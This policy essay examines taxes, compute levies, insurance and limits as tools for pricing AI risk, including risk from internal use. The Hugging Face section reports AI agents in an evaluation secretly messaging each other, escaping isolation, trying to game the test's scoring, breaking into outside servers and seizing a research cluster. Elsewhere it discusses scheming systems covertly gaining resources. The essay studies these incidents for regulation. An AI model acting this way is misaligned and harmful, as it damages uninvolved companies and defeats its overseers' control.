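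A tax on sales could even increase internal use, because it would make selling access less profitable. Suppose a developer can either sell a drug company $10 million of access to its model or use the same computing power in its own drug-research unit. With a 10 per cent sales tax, the developer would owe $1 million if it sold the access and nothing if it used the computing power itself.

### What developers report about the scale

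Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and describe its own operations. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic has also reported that about 30,000 agents run at a time on its main internal platform. Neither figure includes the number of tokens the agents use, which would be needed to calculate a token tax.

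According to the filing, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly payroll (excluding share awards) in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, but they also write it to attract investors, and Anthropic presents its heavy internal use as a competitive advantage.

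The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. The filing does not show how much of the larger sum went to running finished models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done one of the few outside checks. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check.

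### Why internal use could be dangerous

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that companies may never release some of them. A company that automates its researchers' work can extend its lead over rivals, so it may decide to keep its best systems for internal use.

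They focus on two dangers, either of which could come from a model with no customers. One is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to help build its successors. The system could gain access to computing and other resources without anyone noticing. The other is that AI could speed up a company's research so much that the company becomes powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders know what is happening.

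The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic has not withdrawn from the market, although it restricts access to some models. Its revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which makes a runaway process inside one company look less imminent. But *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

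Internal use can also make AI safer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say it is uncertain whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research. If a company's agents find flaws in its models and the company shares the fixes, outsiders benefit, so a corrective tax on that work should be low or even negative.

When Stix and colleagues wrote, there was no public evidence on whether companies ran their internal systems with too little scrutiny. OpenAI had a serious incident fifteen months later.

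### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet during training. In July, OpenAI tested one of these models and several others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of hacking tasks. It wanted to find out what the models could do, so it used weaker safeguards than it does for customers.

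Agents stuck on their tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were involved.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say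 it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that breached Hugging Face also accessed the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another, unnamed service. By 19 July, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A corrective tax should cover the damage to the other companies, which had no say in the tests, but not the damage to OpenAI itself.

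The main model behind the attack had no customers, so OpenAI would have owed nothing for running it under a tax on sales. It would have owed something under a tax on all tokens, but probably too little to matter. If each of the 1,200 agents had used 100 million tokens, a levy of 50 cents per million would have come to $60,000, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have cancelled an important safety test to save that amount.

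The number of tokens was still relevant, though. OpenAI says that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning mainly drove the incident, so a higher tax rate on very long runs would have applied to the right runs. But the choice of tasks mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have reduced the risk more than any plausible token tax.

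### Taxing a sale that never happened

Tax law can already charge a business for what it supplies to itself. Under value-added tax (VAT), a business normally pays tax on its purchases and reclaims it if its own sales are taxable. A bank can't reclaim all of it, because many financial services are exempt, so it could save tax by printing its own leaflets instead of paying a printer. To prevent this, EU law lets governments adopt self-supply rules, which treat some in-house work as a sale from the business to itself.

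Even with these rules, ordinary VAT would raise little or nothing from a developer's internal use, because a developer that sells taxable services could reclaim the tax. A risk tax would need to treat internal use as a sale without letting the developer reclaim it.

Officials would also have to value the tokens. EU law values services that a business supplies to itself at the market price, but values services it gives away for private use at the cost of providing them. For AI, the two values are far apart. In the figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Suppose a developer with the same ratio of costs to revenue charges customers $10 per million tokens and uses 100 trillion tokens internally in a month. Those tokens would be valued at $1 billion at the market price, but about $150 million at cost.

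| How officials value the tokens | Value per million | Total value | Tax at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | $10.00 | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Price to customers, less selling costs | $8.10 | $810 million | $24.3 million |
| Cost of running the model, plus 10 per cent | $1.61 | $161 million | $4.8 million |
| Cost of running the model | $1.46 | $146 million | $4.4 million |

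The tax is almost seven times higher if officials value the tokens at the market price rather than at cost. A fixed levy of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $50 million under either valuation, which is a good reason to use a fixed levy for internal use.

Deducting selling costs and adding a profit margin are both methods from transfer pricing, the tax rules for sales between companies in the same group. These rules require the group to use an arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. If one subsidiary ran the model and another did the research, officials could start with what customers pay and deduct 19 cents per dollar, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on partner fees and marketing, or they could start with the cost and add a normal profit. If a single company did everything, there would be no sale to price, so the law would still have to treat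 internal use as a sale.

Finding a market price would be even harder for a model that nobody can buy. OpenAI says the main model in the July incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so officials could use Sol's price, but they would then be valuing a system with reduced safeguards as if it were the version sold to customers.

EU energy tax law offers another precedent. It generally treats a firm that generates electricity for its own use as a distributor, so the firm can owe tax on what it consumes. But a refinery owes no energy tax on the fuel it makes and burns on site to produce more fuel. A developer that uses one model to build the next is more like the refinery, so a similar exemption for AI would leave untaxed the use that most worries Stix and colleagues.

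H.R. 10044 might cover some internal use because one of its two measures is the market value of all the tokens a company processes. But at the bill's starting rates, a company that sold $1 billion of tokens would owe no extra tax for its internal use until that use was worth more than $500 million. The bill also exempts some research, so even heavy internal use might go untaxed.

### Counting chip-hours instead

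A tax on accelerator-hours at the data centre would cover internal use without requiring anyone to price that use. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. If a tax on hours had come to 1 per cent of that, Anthropic would have owed about $90 million, at least $59 million of it for training, research and internal use. A tax on revenue could raise the same amount, but the amount owed would not depend on those activities.

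Officials would struggle to charge different rates for different work, however. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool. Data-centre records could show how long the chips ran, but officials would have to rely on the company's own logs to learn what each hour was for. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, so officials would need to convert hours on one into hours on another.

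Separating training from inference would be difficult because reinforcement learning involves both. It also would not identify which hours are dangerous, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during training as well as in tests.

A flat rate per chip-hour could also discourage precautions. OpenAI responded to the July break-in by using much more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. If monitoring added 10 per cent to a developer's chip-hours, it would add 10 per cent to the tax. A developer could also reduce its tax by running fewer safety tests. Exempting monitoring and testing would avoid this, but it would give companies a reason to describe other work as safety work. The July break-in also happened during an activity that would have been exempt.

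It might be better to charge less for hours in which agents can't reach outside systems, but inspectors would need to test the isolation themselves before granting the discount. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents in July, so it would have claimed the lower rate for the runs in which they attacked Hugging Face.

### Duties to report internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these laws. Developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries.

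The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if the model never reaches the market. But they must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

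Companies file incident reports after the damage is done. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, so a shorter deadline starting at discovery would have made little difference. OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities to act. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

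A chip-hour tax would apply to every hour, which would avoid the argument over what counts as extensive use. Faivre and Cen also point out that tax systems already include independent public auditing, which many newer kinds of regulation lack. Auditors could compare a developer's reported hours with its chip purchases and cloud bills. Internal use produces no customer invoices to check, so tips from employees would matter more. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but that might not include an accountant who notices unreported computing.

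A tax return would show how much computing a developer used, while a safety report could show what the models were allowed to do and how closely people watched them. To tax the riskier hours more heavily, officials would need both. Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outsiders track measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's use with its payroll is a rough version of this, but Anthropic disclosed that figure because it was selling shares. OpenAI has put off its own listing until at least next year, and CSET says public information on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Governments could require every large developer to report the same figures in a standard quarterly return, along with the hours each unreleased model ran and the safeguards in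 place.

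## Combining bases, and insurance as an alternative

If every large developer filed a return listing each model's hours, permissions and safeguards, officials could use the returns to charge separately for the one-off risk of a new capability and the risk that grows with use.

### A charge in two parts

A two-part charge could take this form:

charge = fixed part + rate × use × permission weight × safeguard factor

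A developer owes the fixed part when it trains or releases a model. Use could be measured in agent-hours for agents and in computation for everything else. The safeguard factor is the share of harm that a provider's safeguards fail to prevent, so it is 1 for a provider with no safeguards and 0.25 for one whose monitoring prevents three-quarters of the harm.

| Part | Decision it could change | Data it needs |
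|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | Whether and when to train or release a model | Capability tests, and an estimate of when rivals would catch up |
| Use | How much to sell or run internally | Metered hours or computation, including internal use |
| Permission weight | Which systems an agent may reach | Certificates or access logs |
| Safeguard factor | How much to spend on monitoring | Tests by outside inspectors |

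Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million and benefit nobody else. Releasing it would cause $40 million of expected harm, however much people use it. Its agents would also run for 10 million hours and cause $4 of expected harm an hour. Monitoring would reduce that to $1 and cost 50 cents an hour.

If the developer pays only the $40 million fixed part, it releases the model without monitoring and keeps $10 million, while outsiders suffer $80 million of expected harm. If it pays only for use, it installs the monitoring and keeps $35 million, but the expected harm of $50 million and the monitoring cost of $5 million together exceed what the model earns. If it had to pay both parts, it would lose $5 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it. If the model earned $60 million, the developer would release it with monitoring.

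Some electricity customers already pay a charge with a fixed element. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff under which large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85. The tariff protects other customers from paying for a grid built to meet demand that does not materialise.

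The fixed part could also be a deposit, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest a developer could get back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This would give the developer a reason to prevent accidents, but also to hide them. A $40 million deposit would also do little to deter a developer from risking billions in losses.

### Four firms and $100 million

Suppose a government must raise $100 million from four firms that used equal amounts of training compute:

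- Firm A sells a chatbot to 500 million users, who use 10^15 tokens, and it has no agents.
- Firm B sells agents to 50,000 users, who use 10^13 tokens and a million agent-hours.
- Firm C uses its model only internally, for 10^13 tokens and three million agent-hours.
- Firm D publishes its model's weights and meters nothing.

The table shows what each would owe, in millions of dollars.

| Tax base | A | B | C | D |
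|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Tokens sold | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Users | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-hours sold | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-hours, including internal use | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Half from training compute, half from all agent-hours | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |

The example shows which firms pay but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Firm C's agents might run only in a sealed test system, and Firm A's users might include thousands of fraudsters. Firm D owes nothing under any deployment base, so the other firms have to make up its share.

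Permission weights could change the result a lot. If officials gave Firm B's agents three times the weight of Firm C's, perhaps because Firm B's agents hold customers' passwords, the two firms would each owe $50 million under the tax on all agent-hours.

A revenue target also makes each firm's tax depend on what the others do. If Firm C cut its agents' hours from three million to one million, the rate needed to raise $100 million would rise from $25 to $50 an hour. Firm B's tax would double although its agents were no more dangerous than before. A corrective tax avoids this because officials base the rate on the harm and accept whatever revenue it raises.

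### When developers and regulators disagree

Any corrective charge depends on an estimate of harm, and a developer may honestly believe that the official estimate is too high. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this problem with a model of one developer and N identical households.

In the first of two periods, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI is, but also exposes the public to more harm. In the second, the developer either releases the AI widely or withdraws it.

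Let u be what a user gains, after subtracting any harm to that user, and h the expected harm that each extra user does to each household. The developer suffers only χh itself, where χ is 1 if the harm affects it as much as a household and 0 if it is immune. After the test, the two sides use different rules:

- The developer releases the AI if u is at least χh.
- Society gains from a release only if u is at least (N + χ)h.

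The developer also tends to have a lower estimate of h than the regulator does.

A tax on realised harm would solve the problem if the regulator and the developer agreed about the risk. But suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million, and the regulator puts the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 10 per cent while the developer puts it at 1 per cent. The developer expects to pay $10 million in tax and goes ahead, although the regulator expects $100 million of harm.

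A tax on expected harm would charge the $100 million in advance, which would stop the release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, such a tax can produce the right decision about wide release, but it fails at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to profitable sales, so it wants a larger test than the regulator does. To correct this, the regulator would need to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. If the regulator asked, developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less. A single rate per user would suit the average developer but not the others.

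In their solution, the regulator first decides whether the AI needs a test and, if so, how many people can take part. After seeing the results, the regulator approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI. The limit works because every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the one the regulator wants. If the limit is 10,000 people, they all test on 10,000, whatever they believe.

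The model's case against taxes applies to a flat rate per user during testing, not to all taxes. An appendix describes a tax that works as well as the limit. It is zero if the test is the right size and takes at least all the revenue otherwise, so it is in effect a limit on test size enforced through the tax system.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that developers don't compete and that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so a regulator that is far too fearful is right by definition. They also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society and that a release can be reversed. If it can't, as with open weights, the regulator should simply allow or forbid it at the start. The model doesn't cover harm from tests with no outside users, such as the one in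 which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The May 2026 version is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its conclusion differs from that of an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), which found that approval or compulsory testing was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a related model by Joshua Gans in which taxes set in advance work perfectly. The case for staged approval is plausible, but it depends on which problems a model includes.

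### What an insurance premium can combine

Liability works much like a tax on realised harm, except that the victims receive the money. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many leading AI developers may be exposed to negligence claims. When they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards. But an optimistic developer can still underestimate what it will have to pay.

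Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. In the example above, a developer that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would have to pay a premium based on 10 per cent if its insurer shared the regulator's estimate. The premium could also reflect several tax bases at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers consider a system's specifications, safeguards and test performance, and work with model providers to track each customer's usage. The paper's lead author works for an AI insurance company.

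Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose setting premiums from the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claims + λ × average claims in the worst 5 per cent of cases

Here θ is a margin on expected claims and λ is an extra charge for very large losses. If θ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, an agent with expected claims of $10,000 and average claims of $150,000 in the worst cases would cost $27,000 to insure. If a safeguard halved the claims in the worst cases, expected claims would fall to $6,250 and the premium to $15,000. A business would therefore save money by preventing rare disasters as well as frequent small errors.

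For simulated customers, this method's average pricing error was $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when everyone who used the same product paid the same premium. Under the single premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000. The losses came from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, not from real claims, so the accuracy of real premiums remains unknown.

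Whether an action was reversible affected their risk scores more than how widely its effects could spread or how uncertain its outcome was. This somewhat supports giving reversibility a large role in permission weights. They also argue that insurers can't price an unrestricted general-purpose agent because, unlike an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, it doesn't build up a record of comparable tasks.

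An accurate premium doesn't prevent losses unless somebody acts on it. From 1,000 records of agents doing programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that pausing or isolating agents when the records showed danger would have cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent.

Insurance can also make a business less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers, refuse cover or make them pay the first part of each loss. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share and have encouraged customers to treat requirements as a formality or hide information.

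Even an accurately priced premium isn't a substitute for a corrective tax. It may cover the business's own losses, which a corrective tax should exclude. It also leaves out harm that nobody can trace to the business, because no victim will make a claim.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers carry much of their AI risk in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, and they don't charge for it. For example, cyber or property insurance may pay if an AI failure disrupts a company's supply chain, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Insurers call this silent cover. It gives a business no reason to restrict its agent, and may encourage the business to take more risk, because the insurer pays for some of the losses.

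Insurers have begun to exclude AI instead. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that cover directors and professional errors. It applies to almost any use or development of AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.

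These exclusions are optional, and it is unclear how many insurers use them. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to using them. But in July, one of the people who wrote the standard wording told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it. A lawyer in the same article expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

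Some insurers offer explicit AI cover, but the law firm Fenwick says exclusions are more common. Trout and colleagues call the new cover early and inconsistent. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. For now, a law requiring insurance could force developers to buy cover that few insurers sell.

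### Losses too large for liability or insurance

Suppose a company with $2 billion of assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to others is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $1 million, so liability gives it too little reason to buy the precaution.

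Insurance would help only up to the policy's limit. If the law required $5 billion of cover, a premium equal to expected claims would be $5 million a year, and the precaution would save the company half of that. The precaution would be worth buying if it cut a tax from $100 million a year to $50 million, provided the company could afford the tax. This stronger incentive is the main advantage of charging before the harm occurs. But officials would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance themselves, without the claims data that insurers normally use.

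Guerreiro and colleagues find a similar problem when they assume a developer can pay no more than its revenue. A tax on realised harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right decision about wide release, but the developer runs too large a test when the limit applies.

Private insurers also struggle with losses that affect many customers at once. Suppose each customer normally has $10,000 of claims a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty model update raises every customer's claims to $1 million. Expected annual claims are then about $20,000 per customer, and the standard deviation of the average across customers is about $98,500, however many customers the insurer has. Adding customers spreads the risk of independent accidents but does not reduce the risk of one update failing everywhere. Trout and colleagues report that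 three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Trout therefore favours a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes rather than routine accidents. Ideally they would do this through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, which would give each developer a financial reason to check that the others were careful. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company. A mutual of a few developers could still run out of money.

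Trout and colleagues suggest several options for the very largest losses, including government backstops. If a government promised to cover losses above $10 billion, it could charge developers a yearly fee based on their models' use, permissions and safeguards. The fee would effectively be a risk tax, but victims would also be promised compensation. Without a fee, the backstop would subsidise the risk.

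### When to set a limit instead of a price

A government could instead cap the total amount of computing and let companies trade permits to use it. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system to make AI more efficient and reduce emissions, not to prevent catastrophes. They describe two common ways to give out permits free:

- **Grandfathering** gives each company a share of what it used in the past. A company that used 10^26 FLOP might get permits for 90 per cent of that.
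- **Benchmarking** multiplies a company's output by a standard amount of emissions or computation per unit, sometimes with an adjustment for the individual company.

Benchmarking works better for efficiency than for safety, because a company that produces more gets more permits. A government that wanted to limit total risk would have to fix the number of permits first. It could also auction them, which would raise money and avoid rewarding the heaviest past users.

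Trading permits could make the largest models more dangerous. Suppose ten developers each have permits for 10^26 FLOP, and one buys all the others' permits. Total computing stays within the cap, but that developer can now do a training run ten times as large as anyone could before. If the main danger comes from the largest model, the government needs to limit the size of each training run, regardless of how many permits a company holds. Compute permits also don't reward safeguards, and neither does a flat compute tax.

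The choice between prices and limits goes back to the economist Martin Weitzman's work in the 1970s. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his result that when companies' costs change little as they produce more, a small mistake in the price can cause a large mistake in the quantity.

Suppose officials expect a tax of $10 per unit to hold use at 50 units, but demand is stronger than they thought and use reaches 70. If every unit does $10 of harm, the extra 20 units are worthwhile because users value them at $10 or more each, and a cap of 50 would have prevented that use. But if the harm jumps to $100 for each unit above 60, the last ten units do $1,000 of harm. A cap of 60 would have prevented that harm even though officials misjudged demand.

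A price suits harms that grow steadily with use and are small enough to compensate, such as mistakes by AI customer-service agents. A limit is better when harm rises sharply past some point, as it might if an untested agent could start thousands of copies of itself. A ban makes sense when the harm could be irreversible, the company could never pay for it, or the people most willing to pay are the most dangerous. Publishing the weights of a model that has given novices working instructions for a biological weapon could meet all three conditions.

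Limits and bans are no easier to enforce than taxes once copies of a model are on private machines, so the government would have to apply them before the developer published the weights. For models that stay on a company's servers, officials could combine limits with taxes by setting a maximum number of agent-hours for each set of permissions and taxing the hours used up to that maximum.
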